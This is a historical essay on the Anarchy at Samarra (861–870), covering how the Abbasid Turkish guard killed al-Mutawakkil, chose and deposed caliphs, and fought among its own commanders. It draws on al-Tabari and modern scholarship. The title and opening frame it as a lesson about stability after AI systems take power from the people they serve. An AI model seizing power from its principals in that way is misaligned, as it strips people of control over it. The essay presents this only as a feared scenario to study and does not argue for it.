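# The Anarchy at Samarra (861–870) and What It Suggests About Stability After AI Dominance

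## The Abbasid caliphs and their Turkish guard, 815–861

Historians call the years 861 to 870 the Anarchy at Samarra. In that period, the Turkish soldiers who guarded the Abbasid caliphs, rulers of an empire centred on Iraq, killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil and then installed and removed his successors. Their commanders also fought one another, and six of the eight most important died violently. The period is relevant to AI because some people who think about AI fear that AI systems could one day take power from the people they serve, as the Turkish guard did before its members turned on one another.

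A caliph claimed to lead the whole Muslim community as successor to the Prophet Muhammad. The Abbasids, descendants of Muhammad's uncle, had held the office since 750. The caliph appointed governors and judges, received the taxes and commanded the armies. He could name heirs, but there was no fixed rule of succession, and in practice a man became caliph when the leading people of the capital swore allegiance to him. The caliph had to be an Abbasid, so soldiers who controlled the capital could decide which member of the family ruled, and could kill him, but could not take the title themselves. They needed a figurehead whose name they could use, and they tried to control his decisions. Most of what is known about these years comes from al-Tabari's chronicle. George Saliba, who translated part of it as *The Crisis of the ʿAbbasid Caliphate* (1985), quotes a verse in which such a caliph sits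 in a cage between two commanders and repeats their words like a parrot.

### Why al-Mu'tasim bought soldiers

Abu Ishaq, a younger son of the caliph Harun al-Rashid, started the guard while he was still a prince. He was buying Turkish slaves by about 815, and in 833 he became the caliph al-Mu'tasim. From 811 to 813 his brothers al-Amin and al-Ma'mun had fought a civil war over the caliphate. The established soldiery of Baghdad, the Abna', backed al-Amin, who lost. The Abna' descended from the troops of Khurasan, in north-eastern Iran and beyond, who had served the first Abbasids. By the time of the war they were settled in Baghdad, with homes and relatives there and their own views about who should rule. C. E. Bosworth, in his introduction to al-Tabari's *Storm and Stress along the Northern Frontiers of the ʿAbbasid Caliphate* (1991), follows the historian David Ayalon in thinking that al-Ma'mun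 never felt able to rely on them again and looked for soldiers elsewhere. Abu Ishaq went much further in recruiting outsiders.

In theory, a foreigner whom the prince had bought, who spoke no Arabic and whose relatives lived a thousand miles away, would have nobody else in Iraq to be loyal to. Turks also had a reputation as horsemen and archers, and earlier caliphs had employed some of them, though never on this scale. The geographer al-Yaʿqūbī, in *The Works of Ibn Wāḍiḥ al-Yaʿqūbī*, got his account of the purchases from one of the buyers, Ja'far al-Khushshaki. Each year the prince sent Ja'far to the governor of Samarqand, in Central Asia, and Ja'far came back with a group of Turks. During al-Ma'mun's reign the total reached about three thousand. For the years after 833, later writers give figures from 4,000 to 70,000, so the real size of the force is unknown.

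Al-Mu'tasim also bought slaves from private owners in Baghdad, including several who became leading figures of the next generation. Wasif had been a family's armourer, Itakh had worked as a cook, and Ashnas, who became the most honoured of them, had belonged to a Baghdad notable. Al-Yaʿqūbī puts these purchases after al-Mu'tasim's accession, but Itakh was probably in his service as early as 815, so the order of events in that passage may be wrong.

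In 838 the Turkish guard seemed to prove its worth to al-Mu'tasim. On the way home from a campaign against the Byzantines, he nearly lost his throne to Arab and Khurasani officers who wanted his nephew as caliph. The Turkish commanders Ashnas and Bugha stood by him, and their influence grew as a result. But not all the Turks were loyal. The plotters had chosen one of them, a drinking companion of Ashnas, to murder him.

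### A city to keep them apart

The Turkish soldiers galloped through Baghdad's streets and rode down men, women and children. The Abna' dragged them off their horses and wounded them, and Turks kept finding comrades dead in their quarters. According to al-Yaʿqūbī, nobody punished the killers. Al-Mu'tasim left in the autumn of 835 and, after trying other sites, began to build in 836 at Samarra, about seventy-five miles up the Tigris. In a report in al-Tabari, he told the official who bought the land that he was afraid the troops of the Harbiyya, the quarter of the Abna', would rise and kill his slave retainers. From upstream he could attack them by land and by water. Samarra also protected Baghdad from the Turks, as summaries usually say, but the caliph's stated worry was for the Turks' safety.

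Al-Mu'tasim recruited a guard of mainly Turkish and Central Asian troops, settled them at Samarra, and tried to make them a hereditary army with no family ties to the townspeople. Al-Yaʿqūbī describes how the caliph kept them apart. He gave the Turks land far from the markets and crowded avenues. Only men from Farghana, a valley in Central Asia, could live beside them, and no merchant or other ordinary resident could settle in their lanes. They had their own mosques and baths, and small markets with a few grocers and butchers. He bought slave women for them to marry. A soldier could not divorce his wife or marry into the Arabic-speaking population, and his children also had to marry within the group. The wives received fixed stipends, and clerks entered their names in the state registers.

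But the same plan also divided the guard, because al-Mu'tasim assigned the quarters officer by officer. Ashnas and his men received al-Karkh, at one end of the built-up area. Wasif and his men received land beside an enclosure named al-Hayr. Khaqan 'Urtuj, who had built the Jawsaq palace for the caliph, received the plots next to it, with instructions to keep his men together. An ordinary Turk therefore lived, prayed and shopped among the followers of one officer. He had few ties to the people of Iraq, as the plan intended, but he also had no obvious ties to the Turks at the other end of the city. Nothing in al-Yaʿqūbī's description suggests that anybody saw a danger in this.

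It also produced two kinds of soldier with different interests. The commanders were senior officers with their own households, revenues and followers. They held land grants, which were estates, or the income from estates, that the caliph assigned to them. The rank and file lived on pay from the treasury, which depended directly on the current ruler. Al-Tabari records that when a new caliph took office in 862, soldiers could collect their money only after swearing allegiance to him. If the treasury fell behind, as it did in the 860s, commanders still had their estates, but ordinary soldiers had little to fall back on. A faction consisted of one commander, or several acting together, and the troops who followed them at the time. Membership changed so often that a list for one year is of little use for the next.

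Isolating the guard seems to have worked for al-Mu'tasim himself, who died in 842 apparently without having faced any collective disobedience from it. His sons had a harder time. Joel Kraemer, who translated al-Tabari's *Incipient Decline*, thinks it more than likely that living apart helped the Turks consolidate and gain power, and he cites the fall of the officer Itakh. When the caliph al-Mutawakkil, al-Mu'tasim's second son to rule, decided to get rid of him in 849, the caliph's agents trapped Itakh in Baghdad. The chronicle's narrator says they could not have taken him in Samarra, the capital founded thirteen years earlier, because there he could have called on his men to kill all his opponents.

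By then the commanders not only guarded the palace but also governed provinces, often through deputies, and employed their own secretaries. When local forces failed to put down a revolt, as in Armenia, the caliph usually ended up sending one of the commanders. In Kraemer's reading of al-Tabari, they shared the management of the empire with the civil officials, and the caliphs' attempts to free themselves from the commanders had little success. Al-Wathiq, who ruled from 842 to 847, arrested and fined a group of leading secretaries, many of whom worked for the commanders Itakh and Ashnas, but this changed nothing. Al-Mutawakkil tried to move the capital to Damascus in 858. He gave up for reasons that remain unclear, though the accounts mention bad weather and a mutiny over pay. Turkish officers killed him three years later.

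### The other armies

The guard was never the only armed force. It shared Samarra with the Maghariba, or "westerners", whom al-Mu'tasim had recruited in Egypt and perhaps farther west, and with the Faraghina, the men of Farghana whom he had allowed to live near the Turks. Another Central Asian corps, the Ushrusaniyya, came from a small principality near Samarqand. These corps often acted with the Turks, but they had their own officers and grievances, and the chronicles list them separately.

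The Shakiriyya are harder to define. Their name comes from Persian. The translators of al-Yaʿqūbī take it to mean private militias that fought under the patronage of princes or noble commanders, an institution that spread from the eastern provinces into Iraq. Many served in Baghdad, where they rioted over pay with the remaining Abna' in 863.

The Tahirids, the family that governed Khurasan, also supplied the governors of Baghdad, the old capital, and in practice controlled the city. Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir ("b." stands for *ibn*, "son of") came from Khurasan in 851 or 852 to hold Baghdad for al-Mutawakkil. In 862 the new caliph, al-Musta'in, put him in charge of Iraq, Mecca, Medina and the police on both sides of Baghdad, while a nephew took over Khurasan. Muhammad had troops, a large city and money from outside Samarra. A caliph who fell out with the guard could therefore flee to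 Baghdad, as al-Musta'in did in 865.

### Were they slaves?

Ayalon, Patricia Crone and Daniel Pipes all held some form of the older view, that al-Mu'tasim created a slave army and with it an institution that lasted in the Muslim world for a thousand years. As *Military Slavery in the Islamic World* summarizes it, the prince assembled a large regiment of slaves, which helped him to the throne, and he built a capital to house it. This view is modeled on the Mamluks, the slave soldiers who later ruled Egypt. Dealers bought boys on the steppe, and masters converted, trained and freed them, so a grown soldier owed his religion, skill and career to his former master.

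In *Slaves on Horses* (1980), Crone argued that Muslim rulers in particular turned to slave soldiers because dynasties in the conquered lands depended on Islam for legitimacy, which it could not give them. They had to rely on force, and slaves supplied it. Pipes complained in a review that she treated the reliance on slaves as so obviously logical that she never explained it. The complaint is fair, because plenty of rulers short of legitimacy have hired mercenaries instead.

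Étienne de la Vaissière's *Samarcande et Samarra* (2007) challenges the Mamluk model of the guard. The book began as a simple notice of Gordon's *The Breaking of a Thousand Swords* (2001), the standard political history of the guard, according to its introduction as reported in a review published by IFAO, the French archaeological institute in Cairo. De la Vaissière accepts that many of the soldiers had been enslaved but denies that they arrived as boys. On his account they were adults, mostly prisoners of war, whom the caliphs acquired because they could already fight, and their slavery was a brief stage on the way into Muslim society. Iranian and Turkish nobles came with them and brought their own hierarchies to Iraq. He dates the true Mamluk system, with its training of the young, only to the 870s, as a response to the disorders of the 860s.

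Matthew Gordon answered in 2023. He finds little evidence in the sources for the general claim about the recruits' ages beyond the case of Bugha the Elder, who was captured with his sons and so must have been a grown man. He disagrees more deeply on the second point, because he doubts that enslavement ever stops mattering to the person who has undergone it, however brief it was and however grand their later career.

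The evidence seems to support both of them in part. An armourer and a cook who were sold in Baghdad don't look like captive steppe aristocrats. But *khaqan* was a title of Turkish rulers, and al-Afshin, who received his own quarter at Samarra, really was a prince, of Ushrusana. The vocabulary doesn't settle the question. In al-Tabari, al-Mu'tasim speaks of his *ghilman*, which can mean slaves, youths or retainers. By the 860s the usual word for the soldiers is *mawali*, clients or freedmen, and in 862 the commanders still called al-Mu'tasim their patron, twenty years after his death. This gives Gordon some support, since men who had put slavery wholly behind them would have had less reason to use such terms.

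Whether the Turks entered the guard as boys or as grown men bears on why it fell apart. Boys who grow up in one household under one master at least share an upbringing, while grown men bring older loyalties and enmities with them. Gordon passes on a reviewer's suggestion that some of the Turks were captives from wars among the steppe peoples and had once fought on opposite sides.

### Al-Tabari and how far to trust him

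Abu Ja'far al-Tabari (839–923) was about twenty-two when al-Mutawakkil died, and spent much of his life in Baghdad. His *History of Prophets and Kings* begins with the creation and covers the Islamic centuries year by year. He once tutored the sons of al-Mutawakkil's vizier, the head of the civil administration, reportedly for ten dinars a month. He saw the burnt-out shops left after commanders put down a riot in Samarra in 863, and says so in the first person. Many of his informants had witnessed the events they describe, and they were often humble people. Kraemer's introduction to al-Tabari lists a singer, a black slave, a Turkish woman and ladies of the harem among them. He also likes to give exact dates and sums of money, and the sums are useful because pay was central to so much of this history.

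The historian Tayeb El-Hibri warned in 1999 that the accounts of Samarra are also literature. He reads them as a drama in which the Turk plays the rough outsider, reflecting how educated city people in Iraq felt about these soldiers. Several passages fit this reading. In one, an old man stops al-Mu'tasim on a feast day in Baghdad and accuses him of bringing in foreigners who have made orphans and widows. The caliph listens, goes home and does not ride out again until the same feast a year later, when he leads the prayers and then leaves the city for good. The neat timing looks like a storyteller's choice. Another passage concerns al-Muntasir, whom many suspected of a part in his father's murder. Al-Tabari remembers people saying that he would live only six months, like the Persian king who had killed his own father, and this proved true.

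Gordon argues against El-Hibri that a writer who only wanted to deplore the Turks would not have needed so much detail about their quarrels, demands and negotiations. That seems right, and it suggests placing fair trust in the dates, names, sums and sequence of events, and much less in speeches and neat endings. Even the sums need care. Al-Tabari quotes an official, Abu al-Wazir, as saying he bought the monastery land at Samarra for 500 silver dirhams, while al-Yaʿqūbī names him among the buyers and gives the price as 4,000 gold dinars.

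### The caliphs and the commanders

Among these caliphs, al-Muntasir is the one whose cause of death is uncertain. Al-Tabari attributes it to illness, other stories say a doctor bled him with a poisoned lancet, and Kraemer thinks the Turks "evidently" had him killed. The evidence hardly supports that much confidence. Al-Musta'in reigned for about three years and seven months, from his acclamation, which al-Tabari dates to 9 June 862, until Baghdad recognised his rival in January 866. Some modern summaries give his reign as four and a half years.

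| Caliph | Reign | How he died |
|---|---|---|
| al-Mutawakkil | 847 – December 861 | Turkish officers killed him in his palace |
| al-Muntasir | December 861 – 7 June 862 | Uncertain: illness, or poison |
| al-Musta'in | 9 June 862 – January 866 | Abdicated; his successor al-Mu'tazz had him killed in October 866 |
| al-Mu'tazz | January 866 (rival caliph from 865) – July 869 | Soldiers deposed him; he died of ill-treatment in custody within days |
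| al-Muhtadi | July 869 – June 870 | Soldiers of the guard defeated and killed him |
| al-Mu'tamid | June 870 – 892 | Died in office after twenty-two years |

Of the commanders, the two named Bugha are the easiest to confuse. Bugha the Elder, the father of Musa b. Bugha, died of natural causes in 862. Bugha al-Sharabi ("the cupbearer"), whom the sources also call Bugha the Younger, is the one named in the verse about the parrot.

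The fates of these men measure only one kind of stability, the personal security of a ruling group's members, meaning whether they keep their posts and their lives. A second kind is group control, the power of the guard as a whole over its former masters, which could survive while individual commanders died. A third is state order, which covers taxation, territory and public safety.

| Commander | Position | End |
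|---|---|---|
| Bugha the Elder | Senior general since al-Mu'tasim's reign | Fell ill and died, August 862 |
| Utamish | Vizier to al-Musta'in | Soldiers of the guard killed him, June 863 |
| Baghir | One of the killers of al-Mutawakkil | Wasif and Bugha al-Sharabi had him killed, 865 |
| Wasif | Former armourer; ally of Bugha al-Sharabi | Soldiers killed him in a riot over pay, 867 |
| Bugha al-Sharabi | Leading commander under three caliphs | Al-Mu'tazz had him killed, 868 |
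| Salih b. Wasif | Wasif's son; led the coup of 869 | Musa b. Bugha's men killed him, early 870 |
| Bayakbak | Salih's partner in 869 | Al-Muhtadi had him killed, June 870 |
| Musa b. Bugha | Son of Bugha the Elder; dominant after 870 | Died a natural death, 877 |

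## The murder of al-Mutawakkil and the choice of his successors

When the caliph al-Wathiq died in 847, four civil officials and two commanders of the guard, Itakh and Wasif, met in his palace to choose the next caliph. Several people told al-Tabari that the council first settled on al-Wathiq's son Muhammad, a beardless boy, and dressed him in a black robe and a court cap, but found he was too small. Wasif asked how they could give the caliphate to someone who was not even allowed to lead public prayer. While they argued, al-Wathiq's brother Ja'far was sitting elsewhere in a shirt and trousers with the sons of the Turks. Bugha al-Sharabi fetched him. Ja'far feared that his brother might still be alive, and he saw the shrouded body before he sat down with the council. The chief judge, Ahmad b. Abi Du'ad, put a turban on him and greeted him as caliph. He was twenty-six, and he took the title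 al-Mutawakkil.

So in 847 the commanders shared the choice with civil officials, though a commander's objection was enough to block a candidate. The new caliph ordered accession pay of eight months for the regular army, four for the Turks and three for the Maghariba, who refused it. He replied that any of them who were slaves could go to Ibn Abi Du'ad to be sold, and that he would treat the free men like the regular army. Wasif persuaded them to accept.

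Membership of the council protected almost nobody. The vizier Ibn al-Zayyat had snubbed al-Mutawakkil during al-Wathiq's reign and had then backed al-Wathiq's son. In September 847 al-Mutawakkil told Itakh to seize him. Ibn al-Zayyat set out for what he thought was an audience with the caliph, but Itakh's people diverted him to Itakh's house. He died in November after weeks of torture, some of it in a spiked chest that he had been the first to use on others. In 848 the caliph took ten million dirhams from another member, 'Umar b. Faraj. He also stripped a third, Abu al-Wazir, of money and goods, although Abu al-Wazir had given him 30,000 dirhams when al-Mutawakkil was out of favour and short of cash.

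### Itakh's pilgrimage

Al-Mutawakkil moved against Itakh next. Itakh was in charge of the Turks, the Maghariba, the regular army, the intelligence service and the palace, and was also chamberlain, which let him control who saw the caliph. One night, al-Mutawakkil got drunk and picked a quarrel with Itakh, who thought of killing him. The next morning the caliph apologised and called Itakh the father who had brought him up. He then had someone suggest that Itakh ask leave to go on pilgrimage to Mecca. The caliph gave Itakh a robe of honour and authority over every town on the road, and once Itakh had left, he made Wasif chamberlain.

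On the way back, the chief of police in Baghdad, Ishaq b. Ibrahim, invited Itakh to hold a reception in a palace there. Itakh arrived with three hundred men, but Ishaq's guards let him ride ahead over the bridge, held back all but three or four of his pages, and locked the door behind him. Itakh died in irons in December 849. Ishaq showed the body to judges to prove that nobody had beaten him, but one of al-Tabari's informants said that the gaolers fed Itakh but gave him no water.

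The other commanders could have learned from Itakh's death that al-Mutawakkil was willing to kill even the most powerful of them, and that he could do it if he first separated the man from his troops. So far as the chronicle shows, they did nothing in response, and Wasif kept Itakh's post. A commander who thought he was next could not count on his colleagues to rescue him.

### The heir and the estates

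Al-Mutawakkil had named three sons as successors, with al-Muntasir first, al-Mu'tazz second and al-Mu'ayyad third. By 861 he seemed to prefer al-Mu'tazz, as did the two men closest to him, the vizier 'Ubaydallah b. Yahya and al-Fath b. Khaqan. Al-Fath was the son of a Turkish officer but had become a courtier with a famous library, and his interests were no longer those of the guard. Al-Muntasir, meanwhile, cultivated the Turkish officers, which Kraemer says annoyed his father.

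'Ubaydallah also had soldiers of his own. On the morning after the murder a crowd of them gathered around him, including Abna', Persians, Armenians, Arab tribesmen and outlaws. Estimates of their number ran from 5,000 to 20,000. They told him that he had taken them on for just such a day. Al-Tabari never says that the caliph meant to replace the guard, and a single scene is not enough to establish a worked-out plan. But the guard's commanders must have worried about a vizier with thousands of armed clients from outside their ranks.

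In October 861 al-Mutawakkil gave them a specific reason to worry when he ordered letters confiscating Wasif's estates in Isfahan and the Jabal, the mountain country of western Iran, and granting them to al-Fath. The letters reached the office that applied the caliph's seal on 14 October. Wasif heard about them and confirmed that the order came from the caliph.

Al-Mutawakkil then turned against his heir, al-Muntasir. On 5 December, the last Friday of Ramadan, a large crowd came to see the caliph lead the prayer, but he felt unwell, and 'Ubaydallah and al-Fath suggested that one of his heirs stand in for him. He chose al-Muntasir. As al-Muntasir was getting up to leave, the two men proposed al-Mu'tazz instead, whose wife or concubine had given birth the day before, and the caliph agreed. After the sermon, 'Ubaydallah and al-Fath kissed al-Mu'tazz's hands and feet in public. A courtier told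 the caliph that he had known four of his predecessors and had never seen a better preacher than al-Mu'tazz. Three days later, at the feast that ends Ramadan, al-Mutawakkil wanted al-Muntasir to lead the prayer, but 'Ubaydallah talked him out of it again.

One of the women behind the palace curtain reported that al-Mutawakkil, in private, got al-Muntasir drunk, threatened to kill him, and ordered al-Fath to hit him. Al-Fath struck al-Muntasir twice on the back of the neck. The caliph then called on everyone present to witness that he had deposed his son. Al-Muntasir answered that beheading would have been easier to bear.

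### Why waiting looked dangerous

According to an unnamed informant of al-Tabari, the caliph and al-Fath had also set a date for a massacre. On Thursday 12 December they would have lunch with 'Abdallah b. 'Umar al-Bazyar, who would kill al-Muntasir, and they would have Wasif, Bugha and other Turkish commanders killed as well. If this was true, the commanders acted in self-defence, about two days before they were due to die. One reason to doubt it is that al-Bazyar appears as al-Muntasir's companion in another of al-Tabari's stories, set a few months later. He comforts al-Muntasir after a nightmare about his father and tells him to send for wine and music. Perhaps al-Bazyar had changed sides, or perhaps somebody invented the plot afterwards to excuse the killing of al-Mutawakkil.

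Even without a massacre plot, the commanders had reason to act first. The caliph had killed Itakh and was taking Wasif's land. If he lived long enough to replace al-Muntasir with al-Mu'tazz as heir, 'Ubaydallah and al-Fath would dominate the next reign, and the commanders would lose the one heir who was on their side. For the moment, al-Muntasir was angry and available, Bugha al-Sharabi had access to the caliph's private rooms, and the commanders supplied the men who guarded the palace at night. A year later, they might have none of these advantages.

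Acting was dangerous too. A page named Bunan reported that the plotters told Wasif they were afraid of failing and being killed. When he told them not to worry, they asked him to send some of his sons along, and he sent five. With his sons there, Wasif could hardly disown the murder if it went wrong. The request suggests that the plotters didn't trust his word alone, even though he had a strong grievance of his own.

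### The night of 10 December

The main witness to the murder was a slave called 'Ath'ath. Al-Tabari puts the killing an hour after dark on Wednesday night, which by Muslim reckoning began at sunset on Tuesday 10 December, though he notes that some people said Thursday. The murder took place in the caliph's new palace outside Samarra. Al-Mutawakkil had been cheerful all day and had drunk a great deal.

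Al-Muntasir left the party, leading the chamberlain Zurafa away by the hand to discuss a double marriage between Zurafa's children and those of the commander Utamish. Bugha al-Sharabi then told the guests to go. When al-Fath objected that the caliph had not yet risen, Bugha replied that he had standing orders to clear the room after seven measures of wine, and the caliph had drunk fourteen. Only al-Fath, 'Ath'ath, four servants and one of the caliph's younger sons, Abu Ahmad, stayed. Bugha had locked every door except the one to the riverbank.

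The men of Bugha the Elder had guard duty that night. He was away on the Byzantine frontier, and his son Musa, the caliph's cousin through his mother, was in charge. 'Ath'ath names five men leading the group that came in from the river: Baghlun, Baghir, Musa b. Bugha, Harun b. Suwartakin and Bugha al-Sharabi. Abu Ahmad saw their drawn swords and shouted. The caliph asked what was going on, and Bugha al-Sharabi said they were the night watch. When the killers heard the caliph's voice, they backed out of the room. Bugha told them that they were dead men already and might as well die with honour, and they came back. Baghlun struck first and cut off the caliph's ear. Al-Fath tried to shield the caliph, and they killed them both. In a second account, from Zurafa's deputy, Bugha killed al-Fath, and 'Ath'ath ran away without being hit.

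According to one report, a Turkish woman had sent a note about the plot, but al-Fath and 'Ubaydallah decided not to spoil the caliph's good mood with it, confident that nobody would dare attempt it.

The plotters probably survived because by morning they controlled all three heirs. They hailed al-Muntasir as caliph and made Zurafa swear allegiance with swords over his head. Al-Muntasir's servant Sa'id the Younger went to fetch al-Mu'tazz and told him that his father had choked on his drink and that al-Fath, who was in fact dead, had already sworn allegiance. Al-Mu'tazz came and took the oath. When 'Ubaydallah's followers offered to attack the killers, he refused because the killers held al-Mu'tazz. A crowd of soldiers, Shakiriyya and townspeople gathered at the palace gate, and the Maghariba drove them off. About six people died in the crush.

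### Who planned it

The reports of the killing are fairly consistent, though later writers give different lists of names. Al-Yaʿqubi adds Utamish, while al-Masʿudi lists only Baghir and ten unnamed Turks. The main disagreement is about al-Muntasir.

In Bunan's account, al-Muntasir heard the noise, asked what it was and was shocked when Bugha told him. But Bunan was al-Muntasir's closest companion and had strong reason to clear him. Sa'id the Younger, who belonged to the same household, says that al-Muntasir had arranged with the Turks to kill al-Mutawakkil when the caliph was drunk. He adds that 'Ubaydallah had posted men to murder al-Muntasir on his way home, which would make the plot defensive. Al-Tabari also reports that al-Muntasir had asked a group of jurists about killing his father, and that they advised him to do it after he told them things about al-Mutawakkil so shameful that al-Tabari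 declines to write them down.

Kraemer concludes from this that al-Muntasir took part, and he reads the talk of marriages as an attempt to win Zurafa over. That seems the most likely view. Sa'id had no obvious reason to invent his master's guilt, and al-Muntasir removed the chamberlain from the room at just the right time. He also had a lie ready very quickly, sending word to Wasif that night that al-Fath had killed the caliph and that he had killed al-Fath in revenge. The chronicle doesn't settle whether al-Muntasir started the plot or joined one that Bugha and Wasif had already formed, and the commanders had enough reasons of their own to kill the caliph.

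### The brothers renounce their claims

Al-Muntasir owed his throne to the commanders, but he and his vizier, Ahmad b. al-Khasib, soon tried to send one of them away: Wasif, who was on bad terms with the vizier. At Ibn al-Khasib's urging, the caliph announced that the Byzantine emperor was marching on the frontier and that either Wasif or he himself would have to go there. Wasif said he would go. A long public letter of March 862 praised holy war and Wasif's obedience. He received about ten thousand men and orders to stay at the frontier for four years.

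Meanwhile Ibn al-Khasib and the commanders all feared al-Mu'tazz, who was next in line. The vizier told Wasif and Bugha that if al-Muntasir died, al-Mu'tazz would take power and wipe them all out, so they should first remove al-Mu'tazz and al-Mu'ayyad from the succession. The Turks pressed al-Muntasir until he summoned his brothers.

Al-Mu'ayyad agreed at once. Al-Mu'tazz refused, and the messengers dragged him into a room and shut the door. Al-Mu'ayyad went in, found him crying and told him that the right to the succession had killed their father and he should give it up before it killed him too. Both princes then wrote that they had been children when their father named them heirs and were not fit to rule. Al-Muntasir received them with the Turks standing around him. He said that he did not want to keep the throne for his own son. The Turks had insisted, he explained, and one of them might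 have killed his brothers if he had refused.

The words reported in this scene may be unreliable. Al-Tabari attributes the account to al-Mu'ayyad's tutor, the grammarian Ibn al-Sikkit, who according to Kraemer's note died in 860 or 861, before the scene took place. The result is much better attested, because the chronicle preserves the documents. The official letter, dated late April 862, states that the princes acted without compulsion. It tells governors to remove the princes' names from Friday prayers, official correspondence, flags and the brands on cavalry horses.

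### Al-Muntasir's death

About six weeks later, on 7 or 8 June 862, al-Muntasir died at about twenty-five, after reigning for six months. Al-Tabari collects several explanations. One is a throat infection that lasted ten days, and another is an inflammation that spread from the stomach to the heart in about three days. In a third, a doctor bled him with a poisoned lancet, then fell ill and died when his pupil picked out the same lancet to bleed him. Others accused the doctor Ibn al-Tayfuri of putting oil in the caliph's ear or using poisoned cupping glasses.

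In the most detailed story, which survives in only one of the manuscripts, the Turks arranged the killing. In it, al-Muntasir used to call them murderers of caliphs when he was drunk, so they paid a servant 30,000 dinars to poison him and also bribed the doctor. The doctor poisoned a large ripe pear, which the caliph ate, and when he died too slowly the doctor bled him with the fatal lancet. In this version too, the doctor then died by his own lancet.

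If al-Muntasir talked like that, the commanders had a motive to kill him. But the story of the doctor and his lancet is too neat to be strong evidence, and different versions name different poisoners. The commanders also don't seem to have had a successor ready, as they probably would have if they had arranged his death.

### The election of al-Musta'in

On Sunday 8 June the officers met in the Haruni palace and followed a procedure that Ibn al-Khasib had worked out. The commanders of the Turks, the Maghariba and the Ushrusaniyya first swore to accept whomever Bugha the Elder, Bugha al-Sharabi and Utamish approved. The named electors do not include Wasif, who had been ordered to the frontier, or any civil official, although Ibn al-Khasib took part in the choice and Bugha the Elder's secretary administered the oath.

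The commanders ruled out all the sons of al-Mutawakkil. According to al-Tabari, they had killed the father and were afraid that any son who became caliph would kill them for it. The murder of 861 therefore meant that they could no longer safely use the late caliph's designated heirs, and an heir with a good claim also had the best chance of raising support against them. They settled on Ahmad, a grandson of al-Mu'tasim, and said that the caliphate should stay in the family of al-Mu'tasim, their patron. Ahmad was twenty-eight and took the title al-Musta'in.

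In the historian al-Suli's version, which Saliba quotes in his notes to al-Tabari, the officers first agreed on a different Ahmad, a son of al-Mu'tasim. The astrologer Muhammad b. Musa talked them out of it. He said this prince believed that he had a better right to the throne than al-Mutawakkil and that the officers had kept him from it, so he would never respect them. Muhammad's real objection was apparently that the prince was a friend of the philosopher al-Kindi, whom Muhammad hated. Everyone gave way except Bugha the Elder, who wanted a caliph whom the commanders would fear and respect. With a caliph who feared them, he said, "we would then compete among ourselves and kill one another."

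Bugha needed some persuasion before he accepted al-Musta'in. The story goes back to his secretary, who had administered the oath that day. The secretary was in a position to know, but he was also likely to flatter his old master, and by the time al-Suli wrote the story down, everyone knew how things had turned out. Even so, the argument is serious. A weak caliph could not take revenge on the commanders, but he also could not settle a quarrel between two of them or punish whichever one attacked the other.

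Before sunrise the next morning, al-Musta'in went in procession to the public audience hall, wearing caliphal robes and walking behind a man carrying the ceremonial spear. The officer Wajin had drawn up the Ushrusaniyya in two lines at the gate. About an hour and a half after sunrise, some fifty horsemen of the Shakiriyya rode up from the main avenue with other cavalry and a crowd from the markets, about a thousand people in all. They drew their weapons, shouted for al-Mu'tazz and charged. People said the horsemen belonged to Muhammad b. 'Abdallah b. Tahir, the governor of Baghdad. Some of the guards at the gate went over to them.

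The Maghariba and the Ushrusaniyya pushed them back into a narrow street, where they fought until the third hour of the day. The Turks left once they had sworn allegiance. The crowd then broke into the audience hall and emptied the armoury. Sellers of barley juice, bath attendants and grocers' boys took shields and spears and killed Turks they met in the streets. Prisoners escaped from the city gaol. Al-Mu'tazz had signed away his rights only weeks before, but people were still willing to risk their lives for him. In 865 part of the guard proclaimed him caliph.

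### Why the commanders needed a caliph

There is no sign that anyone in the Haruni palace proposed that the commanders rule in their own right instead of choosing a caliph, though slave soldiers later ruled Egypt as sultans. The practical reasons for keeping a caliph appear in the administrative documents.

The oath of allegiance bound people to a particular man. Under the text from 861, which al-Tabari copies in full, whoever swore to al-Muntasir swore to God. Anyone who broke the oath would forfeit his property to the poor, his slaves would go free, his wives would be divorced from him, and he would owe thirty pilgrimages to Mecca. A commander could force people to take such an oath, but they could not swear it to him. Each time a caliph died, the guard had to find another member of the family and have everyone swear again, from the soldiers in Samarra to the governors in the provinces.

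The provinces mattered because the guard controlled Samarra and very little beyond it. In June 862 Utamish's brother carried the oath for al-Musta'in to the governor of Baghdad. People had seen the governor's men in the riot, but he called together his officers and the Abbasid notables and paid the troops their allowances. Saliba describes the governors of this period as loyal to the caliph in name and nearly independent in practice. Obeying an Abbasid required little of them, but it is hard to see why they would have obeyed Utamish. Revenue also depended on having an Abbasid caliph, because he appointed the head of the tax bureau, and its officials wrote and collected in his name.

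The commanders' own wealth depended on the same documents. Wasif held his estates by a caliph's grant, and al-Mutawakkil had nearly confiscated them with a letter under his seal. Killing al-Mutawakkil stopped the confiscation, but commanders still needed a caliph to confirm their title to land or their sons' right to succeed them. When Bugha the Elder died, al-Musta'in gave Bugha's offices to Bugha's son Musa, who had helped kill al-Mutawakkil.

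## How the commanders split and fought a civil war, 863–866

After Bugha the Elder's death, Utamish took most of the new reign's rewards, becoming vizier and governor of Egypt and the lands west of it. Ibn al-Khasib, the official who had designed the election, might have limited his power, but the soldiers turned against Ibn al-Khasib within weeks. He lost his property and went into exile on Crete.

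Al-Musta'in let his mother draw on the treasury as she pleased, and he gave the same freedom to Utamish and a palace servant named Shahak. According to al-Tabari, most of the money from the provinces went to these three. What they left went to the caliph's son al-'Abbas, who was in Utamish's charge. Meanwhile, the soldiers of the guard were short of money.

Wasif had by now returned from the Byzantine frontier. He and Bugha al-Sharabi found that Utamish ran the government without them, although Bugha had helped to choose the caliph. The three could still act together against outsiders, and on 14 May 863 they rode out against a crowd that had broken open the prison in Samarra.

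Three weeks later, on Thursday 4 June, Turks and Faraghina from al-Karkh and al-Dur, the northern quarters of the city, marched on the Jawsaq palace, where Utamish was with the caliph, al-Musta'in. Utamish wanted to flee but could not, and the caliph refused his request for protection. The soldiers waited outside until Saturday, then went in, dragged Utamish from his hiding place and killed him and his secretary. Al-Tabari does not mention anyone trying to save him during those two days.

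Al-Tabari says that Wasif and Bugha stirred up the troops. The soldiers had their own grievance and may not have needed much encouragement, but the two men certainly gained. Wasif received the governorship of al-Ahwaz, in south-western Iran, and Bugha that of Palestine. Wasif also came close to confessing two and a half years later, when he told al-Musta'in during an argument that the caliph himself had urged the two of them to kill Utamish. Wasif had good reason to spread the blame by then, but he did not deny that he and Bugha had a part in the killing.

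### Baghir's estate

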